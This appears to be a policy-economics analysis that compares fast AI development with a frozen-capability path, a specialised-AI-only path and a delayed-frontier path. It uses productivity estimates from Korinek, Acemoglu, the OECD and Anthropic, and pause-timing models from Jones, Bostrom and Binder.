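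Comparing AI with present-day incomes causes little error over short periods. Ordinary growth raises incomes by about 0.3% in two months and by 22% in ten years. It is therefore safe to hold incomes constant when estimating the loss from postponing a new model from November to January, but not when assessing a ten-year pause.

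## Comparing fast AI with today's models spreading through the economy

During a ten-year pause in AI development, people and companies would keep using the models they already have, programmers would keep building them into other software, and many firms that have never tried AI would start using it. The frozen-capability path includes the growth from this wider use, so comparing fast AI with that path measures only what new capability adds.

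The best argument for this path is that the spread of AI is at an early stage. In late 2025, American firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. But they estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only about 10% of the work it affects.

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve: slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users adopt. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) projected how AI would spread if it followed the curve of electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium), or mobile phones (fast). By 2034, 30% of American firms would use AI regularly in core parts of their business in the slow case, and only about 60% in the fast case.

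Once everyone who can benefit from today's models is using them, though, growth returns to its old trend, leaving incomes permanently higher. In Jones's AI future, by contrast, consumption grows 10% a year forever.

### From AI use to GDP

Korinek and colleagues' scenario model can be used to estimate how much wider use of AI could add to productivity. In the model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it affects (*m*), how far it has spread across those tasks (*d*) and the productivity gain on each piece of work done with it (*a*). The model measures *a* in logarithms, so a value of 0.30 means that AI cuts the cost of a piece of work by about 26%.

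Korinek and colleagues multiply the three together. A huge gain on work that hardly anyone does with AI therefore adds little, and so does a tiny gain on work that everyone does with AI. Their scenarios all start from the same *m* and *d* in mid-2026, but differ in the starting gain and in what happens by 2030:

| | *m* | *d* | *a* | *m × d × a* | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
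| Mid-2026 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.004 to 0.006 | under 1% higher |
| 2030, modest change | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.012 | 1.6% higher |
| 2030, substantial change | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.054 | 8.3% higher |
| 2030, extreme change | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 32.4% higher |

They multiply this product by 0.6 to get a figure for the whole economy, because workers receive 60% of national income. The result is roughly the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. RAND explains that labour productivity, or output per hour worked, also rises when workers become more skilled or have more equipment, and that TFP growth is the part of the increase these two causes don't explain.

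In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by about 3%, but GDP rises by 8.3% because AI also attracts investment. When AI takes over a task, the money that paid a worker goes to computers and other capital instead, so firms want more capital. By 2030 the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI.

Acemoglu (2024) points out in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that the extra investment in that capital comes out of consumption, so the additional GDP it produces does not add to people's welfare. Growth-risk models value consumption, so the rise in GDP probably overstates AI's value in them, and the rise in TFP is a safer guide.

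### Freezing the models and spreading them

AI affects more tasks by 2030 in all three scenarios, so none of them is a freeze. The same equations can also describe a freeze, and the results below extend the model to that case, which Korinek and colleagues do not report.

If diffusion rises from 0.10 to 0.60, its level in the extreme scenario, while *m* stays at 0.14 and *a* at 0.30, the product of the three rises sixfold, from 0.0042 to 0.025. TFP ends up about 1.5% higher than without AI. With the modest scenario's assumptions about automation and new tasks, GDP ends up 3.4% higher, and today's use already provides about 0.6 points of that.

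That is about twice the effect of the modest scenario, in which AI keeps improving until 2030 but people are slow to use it. Wider use of old models can therefore have a larger effect than better models that are adopted slowly.

The result depends on what AI does to jobs. In the modest scenario, half of AI use replaces workers and half helps them. One new task for people appears for every two that AI automates. In the extreme scenario, the starting gain is 0.45, 90% of AI use replaces workers, and no new tasks appear. On those assumptions, spreading today's models would raise GDP by 8.3%. Total factor productivity would rise by about 2.3%, so most of the difference between the two GDP figures comes from extra investment.

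The benefit also depends on how long the spread takes. Diffusion reaches 0.60 at the start of 2030 on the extreme scenario's curve, in mid-2031 on the substantial scenario's, and in late 2037 on the modest scenario's. With the modest scenario's other assumptions, wider use would therefore add about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth for three and a half years on the fastest curve, or about a quarter of a point a year for eleven years on the slowest.

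For a fair comparison with fast AI, diffusion should be the same on both paths. The next table takes each scenario's diffusion in 2030 but keeps the affected tasks and the gain per task at their mid-2026 values:

| Scenario for 2030 | *m × d × a* with progress | *m × d × a* with frozen *m* and *a* | Share that needs no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.012 | 0.0084 | 70% |
| Substantial | 0.054 | 0.0196 | 36% |
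| Extreme | 0.24 | 0.0378 | 16% |

The choice between the no-AI path and the frozen-capability path matters most to people who expect little from AI. In the modest scenario, comparing fast AI with no AI makes progress between now and 2030 look more than three times as valuable as it is. In the extreme scenario, the same comparison overstates the value of that progress by about a fifth. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy can therefore use the no-AI path without a large error in estimated income, at least over these few years.

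The table is slightly biased against fast AI. Better models would probably also spread faster, because people have more reason to adopt a tool that makes fewer mistakes. If so, a freeze would reduce diffusion as well as the other two quantities.

### New uses for old models

Holding *m* at 0.14 is probably too strict, because the figure reflects observed use, not what AI can do. For each occupation, it is the share of working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Uses where Claude only assists a person count as half. The average is 22% in cognitive jobs and 1% in other jobs, which gives 14% overall.

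If every model stopped improving tomorrow, people would still find new tasks that today's models can do. A task that hardly anyone gives to Claude counts as zero now, even if Claude could do it well, so *m* could change while capability stays fixed.

It is hard to know how far *m* could rise. Korinek and colleagues take their values for 2030, which run from 0.2 to 0.5, from Eloundou and colleagues' 2024 ratings of which tasks AI could speed up significantly. But Filippucci and colleagues explain that those ratings describe the language models of 2023, alone or with extra software built on top of them. In that sense, even the extreme scenario's 0.5 may not require better models than those available in 2023.

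If people on the frozen-capability path eventually find uses for AI in 30% of tasks, the middle of the rated range, then multiplying that share by diffusion of 0.60 and a gain of 0.30 gives 0.054, the same as in the substantial scenario. These new uses would raise the TFP gain under the freeze from 1.5% to 3.2%.

This is optimistic, because people probably began with the tasks that suit AI best. On the remaining tasks, AI may save less than 26% of the cost, and people may use it less often. Raters who judge a task from a written description can also miss reasons AI would not work in a real office. But holding *m* constant is harder to justify, because it assumes that people have already found every good use for a technology that most firms have yet to adopt.

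### Anthropic's estimate for current models

A more direct way to estimate the value of today's models is to look at the time they save. Tamkin and McCrory did this for Anthropic in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025). They had Claude estimate how long the task in each of 100,000 conversations would take a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

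They then matched the tasks to occupations and weighted each task by its share of the economy's total pay. They counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. If the whole economy took ten years to adopt the models fully, American labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster. Since 2019 it has grown 1.8% a year, so growth would double.

Anthropic assumes that neither the models nor people's skill in using them improves during those ten years, and says the result "isn't a prediction of the future". This assumption makes the result a poor forecast but a natural candidate for the frozen-capability path.

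The 80% time saving is the weakest part of the estimate, because Claude was judging its own usefulness and could not see the time people spent checking and correcting its work after a conversation ended. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. The correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, so Claude's estimates are informative. But this tested only how well Claude estimates the time a task takes without AI. Randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases AI made people slower. Some of those trials used older models, which may explain part of the gap.

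The sample also favours AI, because people mostly bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. The calculation then applies the same saving to every instance of a task in the economy, including those where people had good reason not to use Claude.

In January 2026, Anthropic's fourth Economic Index report revised the estimate, using a million conversations and a measure of how often Claude succeeded. On Claude.ai, the chat service, Claude succeeded at around two-thirds of tasks. Multiplying the time saved on each task by the success rate reduced the estimated gain from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year. For the API, which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software, the gain fell to 1.0. These estimates may still be too high, because they count a failed task as saving no time when it may have wasted some.

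A second correction accounts for bottlenecks. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster with AI still spends as long in the classroom. If tasks within a job are hard to substitute for one another, to the degree that Korinek and colleagues also assume, both corrections together lower the gain to 0.8 points a year for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. If workers can easily shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the uncorrected gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

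The largest uncertainty, discussed in a footnote, is whether to count tasks that appeared only rarely in the million conversations. This choice affects the estimate more than either correction does. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would give an uncorrected gain of about 5 points a year. The researchers instead required at least 200 because that threshold reproduced their earlier result, so the larger sample is not independent evidence for the 1.8 points.

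### Why other economists find smaller gains

Acemoglu's estimate is much lower. AI could affect 20% of American work, but only 23% of that would be profitable to do with AI within ten years, which leaves 4.6%. On those tasks AI would cut total costs by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade. GDP would rise by 0.93% to 1.16%, or about 0.1 percentage points a year.

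Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies looked at tasks that are easy to learn. In work where success depends on context and is hard to measure, AI may save only a quarter as much. Allowing for that reduces the TFP gain to 0.53%.

Estimates from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, fall in between. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. A later study by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues put the range at 0.4 to 1.3 points for the United States and the United Kingdom.

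| Estimate | Work that AI affects | Adoption within ten years | Saving on that work | Extra labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% of tasks, of which 23% are profitable | All the profitable tasks | 14.4% of total costs | About 0.1 points a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | 10–30% of tasks in manual industries, 50–80% in knowledge-intensive ones | 30–60% of American firms | 30% | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
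| Tamkin and McCrory | Tasks that appear often enough in Claude conversations | Everyone | 80% of time | 1.8 points a year |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Tasks with at least 200 conversations | Everyone | Time saved, reduced for failures | 1.0 to 1.2 points a year |

The highest of the four estimates is about eighteen times the lowest, even though all use the same basic method of multiplying the share of work by the saving on it. Most of the gap comes from two assumptions.

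The first is Acemoglu's assumption that using AI will be profitable for only 23% of the tasks it could do. Without it, the TFP gain would be 2.9% over the decade instead of 0.66%. Acemoglu applies the 23% to every kind of AI, but it comes from a study of computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. There is little reason to expect the same share for language models, which firms can rent by the word.

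The other is the saving per task. If Acemoglu dropped the 23% and used the OECD's 30% saving, the TFP gain would be 6%. Tamkin and McCrory's estimate implies a TFP gain of nearly 11%. Their 80% cut in time is a log gain of 1.6, around four times the starting gains that Korinek and colleagues take from field trials and leading firms. Dividing Tamkin and McCrory's ten-year total of 0.18 by 1.6 gives 0.11, so their result is equivalent to AI affecting about 11% of work, close to the 14% in Korinek and colleagues' model. The two papers broadly agree on how much work today's models affect, but disagree on how much the models help and how widely people will use them.

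On the frozen-capability path, it seems reasonable to assume that AI adds 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour for about ten years. This range covers most of the OECD's results and Anthropic's estimate after correcting for failures. After ten years, output per hour would be 4% to 13% higher than without AI. Acemoglu's figure is too low for this purpose unless AI stays expensive to use, and Anthropic's uncorrected estimate of 1.8 points depends too heavily on Claude's estimates of the time it saves.

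These estimates measure productivity but not deaths, a gap that matters for growth-risk models. Anthropic's calculation omits AI's effect on scientific research, and Acemoglu considers large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. But today's models might still help researchers find new treatments and help doctors make fewer mistakes. Jones's cutoff is more sensitive to death rates than to incomes, so an economist who uses the frozen-capability path has to choose a death rate for it with very little evidence.

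### Growth forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Economists have also forecast growth directly. In one survey, academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, expert forecasters and members of the public considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. The economists gave slow progress a 39% chance (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026), moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

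The slow scenario includes several years of AI progress, so it is not a frozen-capability path. In this scenario, by 2030 AI can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, complete half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload dishwashers in some homes. An economist who used it to represent a freeze would wrongly attribute the household robots to existing models.

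The survey is more useful for estimating the value of AI progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the typical respondent in every group expected GDP to grow 2.5% a year, while medium-term official and private forecasts are typically 2.0%. If AI progressed extremely fast, economists and AI experts expected growth of 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). That is only about one percentage point above their main forecast. By contrast, the economy grows 15.4% a year by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

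If the survey respondents are right, the difference between fast AI and frozen AI is small, and an economist should not use Jones's 10% growth for the full-speed path. Comparing a cautious estimate of what today's models can add with a forecast of explosive growth from future ones is inconsistent, unless there is a reason better models would avoid the obstacles that hold back existing ones. One possible reason is that an AI that can do nearly every task in a job removes the bottlenecks that limit an AI that can do half of them.

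Differences of opinion about AI capabilities account for only 5.2% of the variation in the survey forecasts. People who agree about what AI will be able to do still disagree about how much growth it will bring. Holding AI capability fixed in an economic model therefore removes little of the uncertainty about growth, so the results should be reported as a range.

### What a freeze stops

"Models stop improving" sounds precise, but several things could still improve after developers stopped training new frontier models.

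Running costs could keep falling as chips and software become more efficient, which would make AI profitable for more tasks and raise Acemoglu's 23%. Acemoglu finds that cheaper chips still leave the ten-year TFP gain at only around 0.9%. But cheaper computing also lets people get better results from the same model, for example by having it attempt a problem ten times and keeping the best answer.

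The software around a model could also improve. Search tools, access to company files and automatic checks all make a model more useful. Filippucci and colleagues count about 50% of tasks in knowledge-intensive industries as exposed to the language models of 2023. Adding software raises that share to about 80%, without any change to the models themselves.

Users would also get better at working with today's models. Anthropic (2026) reports that people who have used Claude for longer attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. Part of this may be selection, because people who get poor results tend to stop using it. But workers have generally needed years to learn to use new technology well. Anthropic's 1.8-point estimate excludes both this learning and the gains from reorganising whole firms around AI. Anthropic notes that this kind of reorganisation has been the largest source of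 productivity gains from earlier technologies.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data such as legal documents or medical records, is the hardest case to classify. A small amount adapts a model to a particular job, which looks like diffusion. Enough of it can give an old model new abilities, which is progress in capabilities. If developers concentrate this training on particular fields, the result is closer to the specialised-AI path.

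An economist could reasonably draw the line in at least three places:

| What stops | What continues | Effect in Korinek and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| New models, better tools, cheaper use and learning | More people use AI in the same way | Only *d* rises |
| New models and further training | Better tools, cheaper use, learning and new applications | *m*, *d* and *a* can all rise |
| New frontier models only | All of the above, plus fine-tuning | *m*, *d* and *a* can rise further, and general capability may improve |

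The top row is the easiest to calculate and the least realistic. A rule against training new models would not stop a hospital from writing better software or an accountant from learning to use AI. The middle row is a better default for the frozen-capability path because it freezes the models but lets software and people's skills keep improving. The bottom row may be closer to some actual policies, but it counts as a freeze only if fine-tuning stays limited.

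### The date of the freeze

A comparison that freezes AI at today's models also needs to specify the date of the freeze. The OECD's estimates of which tasks AI can affect are for models from 2023, while Anthropic's 1.8-point estimate is for models from autumn 2025. Some of the difference between them reflects two years of progress, so it isn't all disagreement about the same technology.

Moving the freeze date by even a few months can change the estimate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's January report gives METR's figures as 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The conversations behind that report predate the release of Opus 4.5, so its estimate describes a freeze just before models could handle the longer tasks. With a later freeze, fewer tasks would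 fail, and the corrected gain of 1.0 to 1.2 points would move back towards 1.8. The gain could exceed 1.8 if people also gave the newer models more kinds of work.

Korinek and colleagues' starting values come closest to describing a freeze today, but they also mix dates. Korinek and colleagues use them for mid-2026, but the estimate that 14% of tasks are affected relies on data from late 2025. Models have improved considerably since then, so a freeze in December 2026 would leave people with better AI than any of these estimates describe.

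The comparison should use the models available when the policy would take effect. A government that debates a freeze now and introduces it in 2028 would freeze the models of 2028, including any that companies rushed to finish before the deadline. An economist who assessed that policy using an estimate for 2023 models would credit fast AI with five years of progress that people would keep under the freeze.

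## Comparing fast AI with progress in specialised AI only

A law against training new general-purpose models could still let companies build better AI for biology, materials science or mathematics, while the most capable general systems stayed at today's level. People on this specialised-AI path would have everything they would have on the frozen-capability path, plus any benefits from the new tools.

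Medicine is the main reason to consider this path separately. People who favour fast AI often point to cures for cancer and ageing. If specialised AI could find the same cures, much of the case for taking the risks of fast AI would disappear.

### The case for a targeted pause

Supporters of a targeted pause argue that only a small part of AI development is very dangerous. They worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research or designs chips, helping to build more capable AI that then does the same work better. They also worry about training that teaches a model to pursue general strategies over long periods. They would ban both and allow the rest. Biologists could keep improving systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and programmers could keep using AI to write ordinary apps.

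On this view, a pause might even speed up other sciences for a time. A model's abilities depend heavily on its training data and the tasks it practises during training. Both take money and staff time, and the leading companies now put a great deal of each into programming and automated AI research. If a pause stopped that work, they could put more into biology. On the full-speed path, companies racing towards self-improving AI might also outbid everyone else for computing power, leaving other scientists with less.

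Supporters guess that spending a frontier model's entire training budget on biology could make AI 10 to 100 times better at it. Nobody has measured this, and it is not clear what "ten times better at biology" would mean.

A pause might also push money out of AI altogether. Investors fund frontier models partly because they expect general AI to do almost every kind of work, and the market for a biology model is much smaller. Other sciences would gain only if enough of the money stayed in AI.

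Even supporters of the specialised-AI path expect any early advantage to fade, because general systems would keep getting more intelligent at full speed and would eventually produce faster progress in biology too. The specialised-AI path could therefore start ahead of the full-speed path in some sciences and fall behind later. A model with one constant growth rate for each path cannot represent this pattern.

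### How far skills transfer between fields

The proposal works best if skills transfer poorly between fields. A company could then train an excellent biology model that was no better at AI research. If skills transfer well, a biology model might pick up the general abilities that the pause was meant to prevent. A general model trained on everything might also be better at biology than a specialised one, so science would lose more from the pause.

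The evidence is mixed. AlphaFold shows how much a system built for one task can achieve, but in mathematics general models have quickly caught up with specialised ones. Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, reached gold-medal standard working from the problems in ordinary language.

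That version of Gemini had extra training in mathematics, so the result does not show that general training alone is enough. It suggests that starting with a strong general model is a good way to build a specialist. Developers on the specialised-AI path could start with today's models, but they would not have the stronger general models that the full-speed path would provide.

Skill transfer also makes a targeted pause hard to enforce. A regulator that limits computing power can look for large data centres, but one that bans particular skills has to check continuously which data and practice tasks go into every large training run. A company could claim that training in machine learning helps its model with biology, and end up with a model that can improve itself. But companies would have less reason to cheat than under a total ban, because they could still make money from specialised AI.

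A biology model could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Supporters of specialised AI think existing laws and institutions can manage that danger more easily than they can manage self-improving AI. They may be right, but an economist still has to include this danger in the risk on the specialised-AI path.

### RAND's tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI consists of specialised systems that only assist people. In Agent World, AI can replace any worker and make copies of itself. The two economies are identical in 2025, and Sytsma simulates them 1,000 times up to 2045, varying the assumptions.

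AI tools make each researcher in Tool World between 10% and 90% more productive. The researchers produce more ideas, which gradually make the whole economy more productive. But the number of researchers is limited, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows.

In Agent World, AI agents do research and ordinary work themselves. Each agent does the ordinary work of one to ten people, and firms can add more agents by buying more computing power. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can grow faster than the stock of computers. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the safety problems and that society adjusts without disruption, so the estimated benefits are closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

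| | Mean growth, 2025–2045 | Median growth, 2025–2045 | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% a year | 1.8% a year | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% a year | 2.0% a year | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% a year | 4.6% a year | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A few simulations with explosive growth raise that average a lot. An economy growing at Agent World's median rate of 4.6% a year would be only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0%. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grows slightly faster because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

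Tool World is probably too pessimistic to represent the specialised-AI path. AI adds only 3% to GDP there in twenty years, whereas wider use of today's models could plausibly add 4% to 13% to output per hour in ten. Tool World's figure is lower because its AI tools raise output only through research. An accountant who uses AI to finish a tax return in half the time adds nothing to GDP in the model. The 3% is therefore better treated as a rough estimate of what better research tools would add on top of everyday time savings.

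Tool World and Agent World also differ in how independently AI works, while the specialised-AI path restricts how general it is. An AI that ran a biology laboratory without supervision would be too autonomous for Tool World but could be allowed on the specialised-AI path. Sytsma finds that agents add little to growth while they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, and that growth becomes extremely fast only when their share is above 90%. If that is right, automating a few sciences would not bring the economy close to Agent World.

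Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would need to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its lower output, depending on the planner's aversion to risk. This is surprisingly little for giving up an economy 3.6 times as large, partly because the calculation discounts the future at 8% a year and ends in 2045. If the difference in growth continued forever, the advantages would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

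In Jones's model, replacing the no-AI path with Tool World barely changes the risk cutoff if only growth changes. If the mean growth rates in the table lasted forever, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 4.0% when the alternative is no AI and 3.6% when it is Tool World.

### What lower death rates would change

Sytsma's model leaves out deaths, and including them could change the cutoff much more. If fast AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate, Jones's cutoff at γ = 2 is 29.0% when the alternative is a world without AI. The table below shows the cutoff when the alternative is specialised AI that also halves the death rate, either immediately or after some years, while consumption grows an ordinary 2% a year. Fast AI still halves the death rate immediately.

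| Death rate on the specialised-AI path | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 29.0% |
| Halves after 20 years | 12.3% |
| Halves after 10 years | 8.7% |
| Halves immediately | 4.3% |

A planner who expected specialised AI to halve the death rate within twenty years would accept less than half as much extinction risk as one who expected no change.

But to match Jones's assumption of a halved death rate, specialised AI would have to slow or reverse ageing. In Jones's model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Real adults' risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years of life. Curing one disease of old age would not be enough, because the patient could still die of the others.

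Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take time to reach people worldwide. If death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall. Specialised AI could, for example, spread the ability to make bioweapons or help trigger a major war. He considers a medical breakthrough without AGI more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

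### Drugs in late-stage trials

The progress of AI-designed drugs supports Bostrom's point about delay. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose in a Phase III trial of rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. The company calls this the world's first Phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI. Phase III is normally the last and largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would mean late 2029 or 2030.

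If Insilico Medicine is right that its trial is the first, no drug from generative AI had completed this stage by September 2026. Rentosertib could still fail, and even if it works, a treatment for one lung disease will barely change the overall death rate.

Regulators also need time after the trials end. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has begun reviewing zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, and should decide in mid-March 2027, about six months after the report appeared. Doctors must then prescribe the drug and health systems must pay for it.

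Rentosertib is weaker evidence about what specialised AI could discover. A drug that enters Phase III in 2026 was designed with AI from several years earlier, and today's systems may find much better drugs, though these will also need trials. Treatments for ageing could take especially long to test, because researchers may have to wait many years to see whether patients live longer. Regulators could shorten the wait by accepting early signs, such as changes in the blood, but someone would first have to show that those signs predict longer life.

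The same delay would affect drugs designed by superintelligence. In Bostrom's main calculations, however, mortality falls to its new level as soon as superintelligence is successfully launched. Superintelligence might design far better treatments and find faster ways to test them, but testing and distribution would probably still take time.

Allowing for the delay for trials makes fast AI less attractive. Suppose fast AI halves the death rate after ten years and specialised AI does so after twenty. The cutoff in Jones's model is then 8.1%, compared with 12.3% if fast AI works immediately. A fair comparison should therefore apply this delay to both paths, and shorten it for superintelligence only if there is a reason to.

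### How lower mortality affects the best pause

Bostrom examines what would happen if medicine improved without superintelligence. He uses a model to find the length of pause that gives people alive today the best prospects, counting both life expectancy and quality of life. Waiting makes AI safer, but some people die before it arrives.

In the simplest of his eight scenarios, AGI is ready to launch now, and safety work reduces the remaining risk by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% for a year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The table gives the best pause length for four levels of initial risk.

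| Annual death rate during the pause | Discount rate | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (twice the current rate) | 3% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 in 40 (current rate) | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

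The 1-in-40 and 1-in-1,400 rates match the 40 and 1,400 years of life in Bostrom's go/no-go model, so the lower half of the table assumes that medicine has already achieved what he expects from superintelligence. This assumption is extreme, and smaller medical advances would lengthen the pause by less.

Even so, at a 3% discount rate the best pause grows only moderately in most cases, partly because most of the safety gains come early. With an initial risk of 50%, the first 1.3 years of safety work reduce the risk to about 26%, but five more years reduce it only to about 20%. Many of the best pauses therefore last exactly 1.3 or 6.3 years, ending just as safety progress slows.

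Discounting is the other reason. In a simpler version of the model, the value of a successful launch falls by about 5.5% for every year of waiting, of which 2.5 points come from deaths and 3 from discounting. If deaths are nearly eliminated, the value still falls by about 3.1% a year. If the discount rate is 1.5% as well, the value falls by only about 1.6% a year, and much longer pauses become worthwhile. The right comparison for the last row of the table is the row above it, because the current-mortality row uses the higher discount rate.

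People could change their plans as soon as they were confident that a medical breakthrough was coming. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that everyone is confident will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. If the death rate fell by the same proportion after those five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would carry about as much risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now, because the last 45 years would each carry a tenth of the current risk.

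Some readers object that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to greatly extend life without superintelligence, a possibility his main results leave out. The criticism is fair, although he gives reasons for expecting medical progress to be slow. In reply, Bostrom allowed that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, and saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. Researchers would then have better AI during the pause, but more capable general systems would have to be built first.

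The cutoff depends on the missing probability. In Jones's model, the cutoff is 29.0% if specialised AI never changes the death rate and 12.3% if it is certain to halve the rate after twenty years. By a rough calculation, the cutoff is 20.7% if the chance of halving is one in two and 25.7% if the chance is one in five.

The drug trials so far give little reason to assume better odds than one in five, since none of them involves a treatment that slows ageing. An economist could reasonably keep the ordinary trend in death rates as the main case for the specialised-AI path and show separately how the cutoff changes with the chance of a medical breakthrough.

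## Comparing fast AI with the same frontier reached later

On the delayed-frontier path, a slowdown postpones AI's benefits by some years, and only people who die during the delay miss them entirely.

Most proposals for a slowdown fit this path. A company that postpones a training run plans to do it later, and even a slowdown of many years is meant to end. A global ban fits it less well. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a safer route to an equally bright future, and that route might not lead to the same AI systems.

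By Bostrom's figures, never launching superintelligence would reduce life expectancy about twenty times as much as delaying a perfectly safe launch by two years. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. A two-year delay would lower the average from 1,400 years to 1,334, a loss of 66, because about 5% of people would die before the launch. Never launching would lower it to 40, a loss of 1,360.

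Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. On these figures, that risk is easily worth taking if the alternative is never launching, but if the alternative is launching in two years, it is worth taking only if the risk would still be above about 16% then. The choice between launching now and waiting therefore depends mainly on whether two years of work can cut the risk by about four percentage points, and how good superintelligence would be no longer matters much.

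### Binder's rule for when to stop waiting

Binder (2021) built what Bostrom calls a "minimalist" model of this choice. In each year before superintelligence, there is a small chance *h* that something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity. Launching superintelligence carries its own risk *p*, which falls as safety research advances. If the launch goes well, humanity is safe from then on. The only aim is to get there, and the chance of doing so by launching at time *t* is

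*e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))*

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the background hazard, *h*. Suppose *h* is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year. If the AI risk is 50%, a year's work lowers it to 45% and raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%. That is a proportional gain of 10%, a hundred times the background hazard. If the AI risk is 1%, another year removes only a tenth of a percentage point, which is about the same as the background hazard, so there is little or nothing to gain by waiting.

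If the AI risk falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is when

*p = h / (h + r)*

With the numbers above, that is a risk of about 0.9%, which takes 38 years to reach from 50%. If the background hazard were 1% a year, the best time to launch would be after about 17 years, at an AI risk of nearly 9%. A constant background hazard eventually kills everyone, so in this model launching at any risk below 100% is better than never launching.

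The model does not include death from old age, so the only downside of a 38-year wait in the model is the chance of extinction during it. In reality, most people who are middle-aged today would die before the wait ended.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom adds those deaths. Before launch, people die at a rate *m₀* of 1 in 40 a year. After a successful launch, they die at a rate *m₁* of 1 in 1,400. The average number of years people have left if the launch happens at time *t* is

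*E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁*

The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is the chance that they live until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years.

Take an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year:

| Years of waiting | Chance of living until the launch | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both | Average years of life left |
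|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79% | 19% | 64% | 910 |
| 20 | 61% | 6% | 57% | 813 |
| 30 | 47% | 2% | 46% | 668 |

The best wait is 9.4 years. In the first year, safety work cuts the risk by five percentage points, while only 2.5% of people die of other causes. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year of work would cut it by just under two points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would have survived an immediate launch. After thirty years the launch is very safe, but so many people have died waiting that, on average, people would have been better off launching at the start with a 50% risk.

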